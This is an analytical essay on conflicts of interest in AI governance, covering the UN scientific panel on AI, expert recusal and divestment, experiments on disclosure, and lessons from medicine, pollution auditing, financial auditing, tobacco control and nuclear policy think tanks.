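The United Nations has a stronger disclosure rule than most conferences or think tanks, but outsiders get little benefit from it. The rule applies to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts write an annual assessment of the technology. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly (2025) required candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal conflict of interest when nominated, and to keep doing so if appointed.

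A June draft by the UN (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, while the final text requires it. But the draft covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts, and the final text dropped those words, so the duty may be narrower. The final rule also doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures.

*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that the declarations were read as part of the selection process and that officials agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. The UN's *FAQ* on the panel says that members serve in a personal capacity and that the UN does not review or approve their findings.

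Some ties to AI companies were obvious from the start. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* identified one nominee to the panel as a senior director at Google DeepMind and another as a principal research scientist at Microsoft. When the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, Ukraine's representative objected that the Russian nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a role managing a large state-owned bank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

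The UN Scientific Panel on AI presented a preliminary report in July that contained no declarations of its members' interests. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out this omission in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They also found that the report named the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of the funding. They did not take these omissions as evidence of capture and said they had no doubts about the members' integrity.

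On September 25, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies the panel was assessing. The UN acknowledged conflicts of interest.

That admission is less dramatic than it sounds, since the UN assumes in its rule that leading experts will have conflicts and asks them to disclose them. The public needs to know whether anyone managed the conflicts properly, but can't judge that while the declarations remain private. If the UN had published the declarations in February, a newspaper could still have criticized the ties, but they would already have been public.

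The disclosure form may also fail to capture ties to donors. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the panel jointly with the journalist Maria Ressa, founded the nonprofit LawZero, which launched in 2025 with support from Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, among others. Both Tallinn and Eric Schmidt invested early in Anthropic. This was public knowledge, but an expert asked to list "financial interests" will think of shares and fees, and may not think of the investments of a foundation that pays for the expert's laboratory. Such an indirect tie is a weaker conflict than a salary from Google, but readers will find it harder to discover and allow for. The UN could ask each member to name their institution's main funders and any large stakes those funders are known to hold in AI companies.

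The proposed remedies differ mainly in whom they would keep off the panel. Tucker and colleagues would let conflicted experts serve, but want the panel to publish every member's declaration and set up a standing committee with power over recusals. They prefer the European Medicines Agency's searchable database of experts' declarations to the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which keeps declarations confidential. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, had earlier suggested an expert committee whose members had no direct ties to industry or government. That rule would exclude staff of DeepMind and Microsoft, who know things about frontier models that few academics do, but might not exclude a professor who depends on a donor with AI shares. Publication with recusal therefore seems the better choice for a panel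 of 40, which can easily spare two or three members from any one chapter.

It is unclear who would adopt such rules. The resolution that created the panel didn't specify how the panel would set its procedures, according to CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, all member governments meet to decide the rules, including those on conflicts of interest. Members of the AI panel can publish their own declarations without waiting for governments to act.

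Tucker and colleagues' article shows how little space disclosure takes. A note at the end discloses that Virginia Dignum belonged to the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and that the authors' laboratory gets grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. The publisher, Tech Policy Press, adds that it has received money from the Omidyar Network, whose fund also supports the panel. These two short notes let readers judge whether the critics have an interest in the outcome.

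### One expert in several posts

A person can declare every interest to every institution and still have conflicts that nobody examines, because each institution looks only at its own decision. Kahl gives the example of Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned. In April 2025 the government gave notice that it would award £720,000, without competition, to Mila, a Canadian research institute that Bengio had founded, to employ the report's writers. Officials prepared a conflicts assessment, as the law requires, but a minister told the House of Lords that they only had to confirm that the assessment existed.

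Bengio also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, the British grant programme partly funded by OpenAI and other companies. The programme then awarded LawZero up to £697,756 over 21 months for a project he leads. The government disclosed both facts and says the board plays no part in choosing which projects to fund.

That separation prevents the most obvious abuse. But the programme says its advisers guide its direction and research focus, so an adviser could favour his own organization without seeing its application, by recommending that the programme fund more of the kind of work his organization does. The programme published its first call for proposals on the day it announced the board, so whether this could have happened here depends on when the board gave its advice. In October 2026, a member of the Lords asked what interests the advisers had declared and what recusal rules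 applied. The government's answer didn't address either point.

Kahl does not accuse Bengio of anything, and governments have good reason to want his advice. The simplest improvement would be for each institution to ask its advisers for a full list of their other posts and publish which decisions each adviser stayed out of. Kahl makes a similar but more modest request, that an institution consider an expert's other roles where they are relevant to the job it is giving that expert.

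### Stepping aside or selling the shares

Disclosure does not remove a conflict, so sometimes the person should also stay out of a decision or give up the interest. While Allan Dafoe of DeepMind chaired GovAI's advisory board, GovAI's recusal rule kept people with a moderate conflict out of the decision but let them give an opinion. People with a strong conflict could do neither.

Suppose GovAI was deciding whether to publish a paper criticizing DeepMind's safety framework. A researcher who had interned at DeepMind two years earlier might have a moderate conflict, so she could explain how the framework worked but not vote. Dafoe would have had to stay silent. This distinction is sensible because someone who knows a company well often has useful facts to offer, while a board chair can sway a decision just by expressing doubts.

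GovAI didn't define "moderate" or "strong" in its statement, or say who would decide which applied. A person with a conflict is badly placed to judge that. The rule also works best for occasional conflicts. Much of GovAI's research concerns frontier companies, so a chair employed by one of them would have to miss many of the board's most important discussions. It is simpler to choose directors without such jobs, as GovAI has since done.

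Dan Hendrycks chose to give up his financial interest in Gray Swan, a company he co-founded that tests AI systems and sells protection for them. He directs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm and hire outside auditors every year. The bill's opponents argued that Hendrycks stood to profit from a law he was promoting.

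In July 2024 Hendrycks announced that he was giving up his stake in Gray Swan and would continue to advise the company without pay. He challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up their own investments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Selling or giving away shares reduces a conflict of interest more than disclosing them does, because the owner no longer gains if the company does well. It can't remove every tie. Hendrycks still had an unpaid role and friends at the company, and he would presumably have been glad to see it succeed. The effect of a divestment also depends on who receives the shares and whether the owner can get them back, details that announcements tend to omit. If the shares go to a business partner on the understanding that he will return them after the vote, the owner still has a financial interest in the company.

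His challenge to the investors was good rhetoric, but they had never claimed to be disinterested, and their shares in AI companies were common knowledge. Divestment makes more sense for someone who asks legislators to trust his judgement on safety, but demanding it of every professor who signs a policy article would be excessive. To publish a few pages of advice, Li or Stoica would have had to leave companies they had founded. A sentence naming those companies would have told readers most of what they needed to know.

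## Does disclosure reduce bias, and what works better?

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't reliably make an expert's advice less biased, and in some experiments it made the advice worse. Virtually all policies on conflicts of interest still include disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency*. Bias fell when experimenters let advisers refuse a conflict, and when they stopped companies from choosing and paying their own auditors.

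### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by having students guess the value of coins in jars. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. Some of the 147 students acted as advisers, who could examine each of six jars closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The rest were estimators, who read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and then made a guess.

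In all three groups, estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers in one group also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, while advisers in the other two earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of those two groups, a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion disclosed how the adviser was paid.

| Average per jar | Adviser rewarded for accuracy | Adviser rewarded for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser rewarded for high guesses, disclosed |
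|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by another $4. The advisers also knew they were exaggerating. They could earn a bonus for an accurate private estimate, and their suggestions exceeded those estimates by $3.32 without disclosure and $7.10 with it.

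Estimators did become more sceptical. The average gap between the suggestion and the guess grew by about $2.50, but that was too little to offset the extra $4. The estimators' errors grew and their earnings fell, while the advisers' earnings rose from $1.50 to $1.86.

One flaw in the experiment is that students tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice often pushed their guesses towards the truth. After disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right (the jars were worth $18.16 on average), but individual guesses were worse because they were more scattered. The fall in estimators' earnings was also only borderline significant.

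Cain's follow-up replaced the coins with the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which people could judge better. The prices averaged about $190,000. Each of the 261 participants kept the same partner for four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. The estimators did discount the advice significantly, but Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings much as it had with the coins. The original result therefore doesn't seem to depend on students being bad at valuing coins.

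### Why disclosure can backfire

Cain and his co-authors propose two reasons why advisers exaggerated more after disclosure. One is moral licence, where advisers feel less obliged to hold back once the other person has been warned. The other is strategic exaggeration, where advisers expect the other person to discount their advice and inflate it to compensate.

Suppose an adviser thinks a jar is worth $17 and wants the estimator to guess $20. If she expects him to believe her, she says $20. If she expects him to discount her figure by a fifth, she says $25, which is strategic exaggeration. Moral licensing could also lead her to say $25, because she thinks anyone who has read the note can look after himself. The coin experiment can't separate these two motives. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined them further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

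Estimators discount too little partly because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain describes an unpublished experiment in which 112 students estimated figures such as the US population. Each question came with a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some students also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted an artificially high or low answer. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. A legislator who learns that a company paid for a reassuring report may likewise remain reassured.

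Other experimenters have found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In one, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and later feedback often exposed those whose advice fell outside it. In another, the person receiving bad advice could impose a guaranteed penalty on the adviser. Advisers in the coin experiment knew only a broad range, so they could plausibly claim that their advice was sincere.

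Cain is defending his own earlier results, but the distinction is convincing. Cain and Banker add that most real conflicts produce unintentional bias. A doctor who consults for a drug company may sincerely believe its drug is best for an uncertain case. Since the doctor isn't lying, disclosure can't help by deterring lies.

### Conflicts an adviser can refuse

Disclosure works much better when people can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) showed advisers a grid of 900 dots and told them how many were filled. The people they advised saw only nine of the dots and had to guess how many of the 900 were filled. Advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When advisers could not avoid this conflict, disclosure backfired, and their advice was on average 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 too high without it.

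In the next experiment, advisers could choose a reward for accuracy instead of the conflicted reward. Sixty-three percent took the conflicted reward if it would stay secret, but only 33 percent did if they had to disclose it. The share of people who guessed within ten dots of the correct number rose from 14 to 35 percent. Most advisers who refused the conflict gave an ethical reason, and refusing cost them money on average.

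A third experiment with university alumni had a similar result. Thirty-nine percent of advisers accepted the conflict when it would stay secret, and 16 percent did when they had to disclose it. Of the 85 advisers who could choose whether to disclose, 20 accepted the conflict, and all 65 who refused it chose to disclose that they had.

The alumni who took the conflicted reward gave advice that was about 145 dots too high, whether or not they had to disclose the conflict. Disclosure helped only because fewer people took the reward.

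Some conflicts of interest in AI governance are avoidable. An evaluator can refuse a consulting contract, and a researcher can sell shares or leave a project before discussing a job with the company under assessment. If they know in advance that a report will name such ties, some will avoid them. But an evaluator can't test an unreleased model without depending on its developer for access, so disclosing that dependence is unlikely to reduce it. Disclosure doesn't always deter avoidable conflicts either. METR disclosed that a member of its team was in job talks with Anthropic, and that person still worked on the assessment.

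In *How Should the US Federal Government Oversee Clinicians' Relationships With Industry?*, Sah (2023) sensibly concludes that clinicians should eliminate their conflicts of interest, or at least credibly mitigate them, as well as acknowledge them. Sah's *The paradox of disclosure* (2023) describes how disclosure can lower people's trust in an adviser while increasing the social pressure to follow the advice. She recommends having a third party make the disclosure and giving people time to think. The pressure is probably weak for someone reading an evaluator's report alone and stronger for an official who meets the evaluator every week.

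### How readers respond

Readers trust research less when they notice a conflict of interest. For *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized survey of economists and a representative sample of the American public. A conflict reduced trust in an economics paper's findings by 28 percent on average. Barrios and colleagues used a model to estimate that a conflicted paper is worth 61 percent as much to readers as one without a conflict.

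The type of conflict makes a large difference to trust. When the company that supplied a paper's data had the right to review the results, trust fell by about half, according to Chicago Booth's *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research*. When the paper disclosed that the company had waived this right, trust rose by 12 percent. AI companies often insist on reviewing evaluators' reports for confidential material. They may have a good reason, but a company confident in its model could make a favourable report more believable by waiving that right where it can.

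Disclosure doesn't show readers which company-funded reports are biased. If they trust every such report 28 percent less, they will trust honest ones too little and may still trust biased ones too much.

Machine-learning papers have often lacked conflict-of-interest statements. In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) searched more than 10,000 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019. Only three had an explicit statement, although 15 to 20 percent of the purely academic papers mentioned a company in their acknowledgements. Hagendorff and Meding discuss Cain's findings but still want researchers to disclose conflicts. That seems right, because it is better for readers to discount a disclosed conflict too little than to be unaware of it.

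### Industry money and drug trials

Laboratory games show how individuals respond to small rewards, but medicine has much better evidence on what happens when companies fund whole studies. The main survey is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), published by Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

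Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies favoured a product, about 64% of industry-sponsored studies would report favourable results and 67% would reach favourable conclusions. They rated the evidence as moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions, and had too little data to say whether sponsorship affected findings about harm.

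The usual quality checks, such as whether a trial assigned patients at random and kept track of them to the end, didn't explain the gap. Industry-sponsored trials did about as well as others on most of these checks, and better on blinding (hiding from patients or doctors who is getting which treatment).

A sponsor can influence a study in ways that such checks miss. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several that the reviewers identified, including how the sponsor frames the question, designs the study and presents the conclusions. A company could compare its new drug with too low a dose of an old one, which would give the new drug an unfair advantage even if the trial were otherwise flawless.

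Some of the favourable results could also have an innocent explanation, since companies prefer to fund trials of drugs they already expect to work. But that doesn't easily explain why conclusions matched results less often in industry-sponsored studies than in other studies.

Newer figures show a similar pattern. Among the most cited trials of 2019 to 2022, 92 percent of those funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 percent of those that also had other funding (*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*). These figures are harder to interpret because they have no comparison group without industry money, and because successful trials probably attract more citations.

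AI governance papers often weigh other people's evidence, so reviews of existing research may be a closer comparison than drug trials. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* examined reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of 23 reviews without industry sponsorship. The difference is striking, though four reviews is a very small sample. Most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias by the standard checks, so those checks didn't distinguish the groups.

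An AI evaluation could pass similar checks and still mislead. An evaluator might repeat every test many times, publish its code and report the statistics correctly, while the company decided which model could be tested, for how long and with which safeguards switched on. Readers therefore need to know who decided what could be tested, and how, as well as who paid for the evaluation. The dispute over how much of OpenAI's training Apollo could examine was about this kind of control.

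### When reputation is enough

Conflicts of interest don't always lead to bias. In *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, DellaVigna and Hermle (2014) found no systematic evidence that individual journalists or whole media outlets favoured films from affiliated studios, or that outlets skipped those studios' bad films. They attribute this to the outlets' need to protect their reputations in a competitive industry. A later experiment, *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, found that concern for reputation reduced the problem while disclosure did not.

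AI evaluators also care about their reputations, and METR or Apollo would lose a great deal if someone showed that they had hidden a danger. But a film critic's judgement is much easier to check, because anyone can watch the film and read a dozen other reviews. If six people assess a company's internal models and the company redacts much of their evidence, a slightly lenient judgement could go unnoticed for years.

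### The Gujarat audit experiment

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, which gave the auditors a conflict of interest much like a paid evaluator's. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system.

The existing rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, much less than it typically cost to take and analyse all the required samples, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the work. They reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, compared with 59 percent according to independent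 measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants, and about half of them entered the new system, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20 percent of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
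4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. The new system cut false readings by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so better firms can't explain the improvement.

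Pollution from the plants also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants discharged less into the water. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits.

Nobody knows how much each part of the system contributed to this, because the researchers introduced the first three parts together and had too few plants to test each one separately. They also expected some parts to fail without the others. If auditors face no checks, a plant can still bribe one it didn't choose. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still attracts clients, even with occasional checks. And if the fee doesn't cover the work, auditors will skip some of it.

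There is some evidence that accuracy pay helped independently. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that auditors became more honest. But the researchers introduced it for all of those plants at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

The Gujarat results are encouraging for the shared assessment fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose, but they don't show what central payment and random assignment would achieve without a second team checking the work.

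### What carries over to AI evaluators

An evaluator is tempted to report favorably when an AI company can hire and dismiss it, just as an auditor is when a factory can. The Gujarat experiment is therefore good evidence for taking that power away from AI companies. It also shows that certificates and rotation can fail when nobody checks the reports.

Checking is much harder in AI. A second team can repeat some tests, such as whether a model completes a hacking task or whether a trick gets past its safeguards. But the team has no way to measure whether those safeguards are "adequate" or whether a model is hiding what it can do. An evaluator answering these questions is like an adviser choosing from a broad range of plausible values. Disclosure is least likely to help in such cases, where a lenient answer is easy to defend, perhaps even to oneself.

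The best substitute for disclosure is probably a second opinion. A funder could pick one in five assessments at random, give another team the same access, and have it write its conclusions before seeing the first team's. It would be suspicious if the same evaluator were always more lenient over a long run of disagreements, though a single disagreement wouldn't prove bias, because honest experts differ.

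Paying AI evaluators a bonus for accuracy would be a mistake for these judgements, and a fixed fee is safer. A factory auditor earns the bonus by matching a measurement, but an AI evaluator would earn it by guessing what the other team would say. An evaluator who noticed a danger everyone else had missed would therefore lose the bonus.

Evaluators could make some of their judgements easier to check by stating them as forecasts. For example, an evaluator could give a 10 percent chance that outside researchers will defeat a safeguard within six months, instead of calling the safeguard strong. After 50 such forecasts, readers could see whether the evaluator was too optimistic, especially about companies that paid it. This wouldn't work for rare catastrophes, which are the main reason for testing frontier models.

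The small number of frontier models also makes bias harder to detect. Suppose unpaid evaluators judged models safe to release 50 percent of the time and paid evaluators 67 percent of the time. Lundh and colleagues found the same ratio for favourable conclusions. Researchers would need about 130 assessments from each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. They would need fewer if both groups assessed the same models, but a trial with one or two models would provide very little evidence.

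Someone also has to act on honest reports. Gujarat's regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, and about a tenth of the plants had lost their utilities at least once in the year before the experiment. If an AI company can release a model despite a damning assessment, a more independent evaluator will give the public better information but may not make the model safer.

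## How do the rules compare with those in medicine, auditing and other policy fields?

AI governance organizations mostly write their own conflict-of-interest rules and check their own compliance. Among the fields people compare them with, American financial auditing has the most complete rules, backed by law and an outside inspector, though companies still pay their own auditors. Illinois will require independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, but its law copies only some of the rules for financial auditing.

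### Medicine

Many leading medical journals use the same disclosure form, written by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Authors list all support for the paper since they began planning it. They also list other ties from the past 36 months, such as consulting fees, shares, unpaid board seats and gifts of equipment or services. In an AI version of the form, gifts of services would include free tokens. Journals can correct or retract a paper if its authors left something out, but they mostly take authors at their word.

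In the United States, readers can compare a doctor's disclosure form with a public register. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report what they pay doctors and teaching hospitals, even for a modest lunch. A federal agency publishes the reports in a database called Open Payments, and the government can fine companies that omit payments. In 2018, José Baselga, chief medical officer of a leading New York cancer hospital, resigned within days of a report by *The New York Times* and ProPublica that he had failed to disclose company ties in dozens of articles. The register had recorded many of the payments.

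The register is useful because the company reports the payment, so an author who fails to disclose it can still be caught. AI governance has no equivalent. If a developer paid a law professor $40,000 for advice, the public would learn of it only if one of them chose to disclose it. A compulsory register would need legislation, but frontier AI companies could easily publish a joint list of their payments to evaluators, academics and think tanks because there are so few of them. The list could include free tokens, valued at list price.

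Cochrane, which published the main survey of industry-sponsored drug trials, also limits who may fund or write its reviews. Companies with an interest in the result can't fund a review, and their employees can't be authors. Since 2020, Cochrane has required at least two thirds of a review's authors, including the first and last, to have no relevant financial conflict. Cochrane's own editors enforce this.

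If an AI evaluator adopted the same proportion, at least four people on a team of six, including the leader, would have no recent financial tie to the company being assessed. The other two could be former employees who know how its systems work. No AI evaluator appears to have such a rule.

### Tobacco control

Tobacco control has the broadest restrictions on contact with industry. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their tobacco policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". More than 180 parties have accepted this duty, though the United States has not ratified the treaty. Guidelines from 2008 advise governments to meet tobacco companies only when regulation requires it, to make those meetings transparent, and to refuse partnerships. The treaty has no penalties for governments that fail to comply.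 Countries report their own progress, and campaign groups rank them by how much interference they allow.

Some journals have added their own bans. *The BMJ*, a British medical journal, announced in 2013 that it would no longer publish research funded by the tobacco industry. The WHO has also rejected money that comes through an intermediary. In 2017 Philip Morris International pledged about $80 million a year to a new charity, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The charity described itself as independent, but the WHO refused to work with it and urged governments to do the same.

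The nearest equivalents in AI governance are refusals by individual organizations such as AI Now. The British government accepts OpenAI's money for the Alignment Project, a kind of partnership that the tobacco guidelines would rule out.

AI governance organizations can copy only part of this approach. The guidelines assume that the industry's interests and public health are irreconcilable, which is much harder to argue about companies whose products also help people write software or find drugs. Scientists can also learn what cigarettes do by studying smokers, without a tobacco company's help, while AI evaluators depend on developers for access to their models. So an evaluator could reasonably copy the ban on industry money, including money from a foundation a company set up, but not the ban on contact.

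### Financial auditing after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore had a large consulting income to protect, and it was auditing work that it had helped design. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (*Public Law 107–204*, 2002), which changed the rules for auditors of listed companies in four main ways.

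The first change barred accounting firms from auditing a company while also doing its bookkeeping, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets or running its internal audits. Other services, such as tax advice, generally need advance approval from the client's audit committee, and the client must disclose that approval to investors. A similar ban in AI would stop Apollo from selling its monitoring software to a company whose safeguards it assesses.

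The partner who leads an audit and the one who reviews it must also rotate off after five years in a row. The accounting firm can keep the client indefinitely, since Congress only ordered a study of whether firms should rotate too. Five years would be too long for AI evaluators, several of which are less than five years old.

The Act's waiting period restricts the audit firm but lets the auditor take a job with the client. A firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on its audit for the firm during the previous year. Under a similar rule, if a METR evaluator left to run safety at Anthropic, METR would have to stop assessing Anthropic for up to a year, which would give METR a reason to discourage such moves.

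This rule wouldn't have covered the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic. A separate professional rule for American accountants does cover such talks: anyone on an audit team who discusses a job with the client must promptly tell the firm and leave the audit until the talks are over. METR kept its evaluator on the assessment, which fell short of ordinary accounting practice.

Finally, the Act created an outside inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Listed companies pay for most of its work through a compulsory fee proportional to their market value. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, approves the budget. A company that dislikes the board's work can't stop paying, whereas AI companies could stop paying into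 the voluntary assessment fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed.

But the fee funds only the inspection of auditors, and each company still chooses its own auditor and pays for the audit. Congress tried to limit this conflict of interest by moving the choice from executives to an audit committee of independent directors. The committee hires, pays and oversees the auditor, and its members may not accept consulting fees from the company. AI developers could do the same now by having independent directors, rather than the team whose model is being tested, choose the evaluators.

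The reforms have had mixed results. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors still depended on their clients afterwards, and that PCAOB inspections repeatedly raised concerns about carelessness and box-ticking. Cohn's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (2026) reports lower error rates at the six largest firms, but this doesn't necessarily mean that auditors have become more willing to confront a valuable client.

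Regulators also want to relax some auditing rules. In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting most listed companies from having an outside auditor test their financial safeguards, a requirement that managers had long disliked (Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026)). The PCAOB wants to drop a 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

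The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, denied at a conference in June that the agency is weakening the independence standards themselves (Thomson Reuters' *SEC chief accountant Hohl dispels rumors of weakening auditor independence rules* (2026)). The PCAOB plans to redesign its inspections around firms' quality controls, and Hohl thinks the new inspections may be tougher on firms, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *AIA conversation with SEC leaders*. He may be right, but inspectors will probably depend more on those controls if no outside expert has to evaluate them.

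### Nuclear weapons policy

Think tanks that study nuclear weapons are a closer match for AI policy groups than accounting firms are. They sell few services, much of their subject is secret, and they have few large donors without a stake in nuclear weapons. The MacArthur Foundation was one of only two large foundations active in the field, and its decision to leave probably increased the influence of arms companies and governments.

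In *No such thing as a free donation*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) investigated how think tanks' research is affected by funding from companies that help build nuclear weapons and from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. They checked for such funding at influential foreign policy think tanks, mostly in Europe and the United States, with others in China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea. They also interviewed people who give or manage grants, including a sponsorship manager at a company involved in making nuclear weapon systems, and people who have worked at think tanks.

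The two researchers concluded that funders with a stake in nuclear weapons were shaping the debate, partly because analysts censored themselves. Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) emphasizes their evidence that the nuclear industry also worked to silence critics. Abdalla and Abdalla had less direct evidence about AI, because they counted financial ties but didn't ask researchers what those ties had stopped them from writing.

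Interviews are an imperfect way to measure self-censorship, because current employees have a reason to deny it and former ones may have a grievance. Think tanks usually reply that their donors don't control their findings, as the Tarbell Center did about the journalists it pays. Many analysts sincerely support deterrence, and funders may choose them without changing anyone's mind. That would be less sinister than censorship, but readers would still hear more from one side.

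In *Nuclear weapons stakeholders threaten independent analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas call for more transparency about funding as a first step. Their own research programme at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, goes further and refuses money from parties with a stake in nuclear weapons as well as from anti-nuclear activists. The AI equivalent would be to refuse money from AI companies and from donors already convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe. None of the five organizations that refuse company money goes that far, and METR and GovAI would lose several of their main funders if they did.

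A similar study of AI governance would be worth doing. Researchers could ask current and former staff of evaluators and think tanks whether they had ever softened or dropped a finding because of a funder, and compare answers across groups with different funding sources. Anonymous interviews might reveal pressure that donor lists don't show.

### General think tanks and congressional witnesses

The Brookings Institution, one of the oldest American think tanks, promises that its scholars reach their own conclusions and that it will refuse gifts from donors who try to influence them. Brookings enforces these rules itself. Its restrictions on how outside scholars use its name led to a well-known resignation.

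In 2015 Robert Litan, an economist with an unpaid Brookings fellowship, told a Senate committee that a proposed rule for financial advisers would harm small investors. His evidence came from a study that an investment company had paid for. Litan had disclosed the company's support, but Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to Brookings that his account of its role was vague. Brookings said he had broken its rule against using a Brookings title when testifying, and he resigned. His defenders thought Brookings had given in to a powerful senator.

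Litan had disclosed the sponsor, which is more than many witnesses do, but the Brookings name could have made a company-funded study seem more independent than it was. The AI policy article by 17 researchers created the same problem when it listed five authors with company ties only under their universities. A think tank could avoid such disputes by requiring outside fellows to name a study's sponsor wherever they use their think tank title.

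The House of Representatives has a binding disclosure rule for witnesses who don't work for the government. They must report any federal grants, federal contracts or foreign government money related to the hearing that they or the organization they represent received in the past 36 months. They must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of any organization with an interest in the hearing's subject. House committees publish the forms but seldom investigate them.

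This rule doesn't cover most of the funding that people argue about in AI governance. A witness would not have to disclose that their think tank has a grant from OpenAI or gets most of its budget from Coefficient Giving, though a witness who was an unpaid adviser to OpenAI would have to declare the post. The House could fix this by asking witnesses to name their organization's five largest private funders. Until it does, AI groups could put that information in the first paragraph of their written testimony.

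### The UN climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after an outside review criticized it for not having one. Authors and senior officials declare their interests before they are appointed and report any changes. Someone with a conflict that can't be resolved may not serve, unless they have something unique to contribute and the panel can manage the conflict. In that case, the panel must disclose the conflict and explain its decision.

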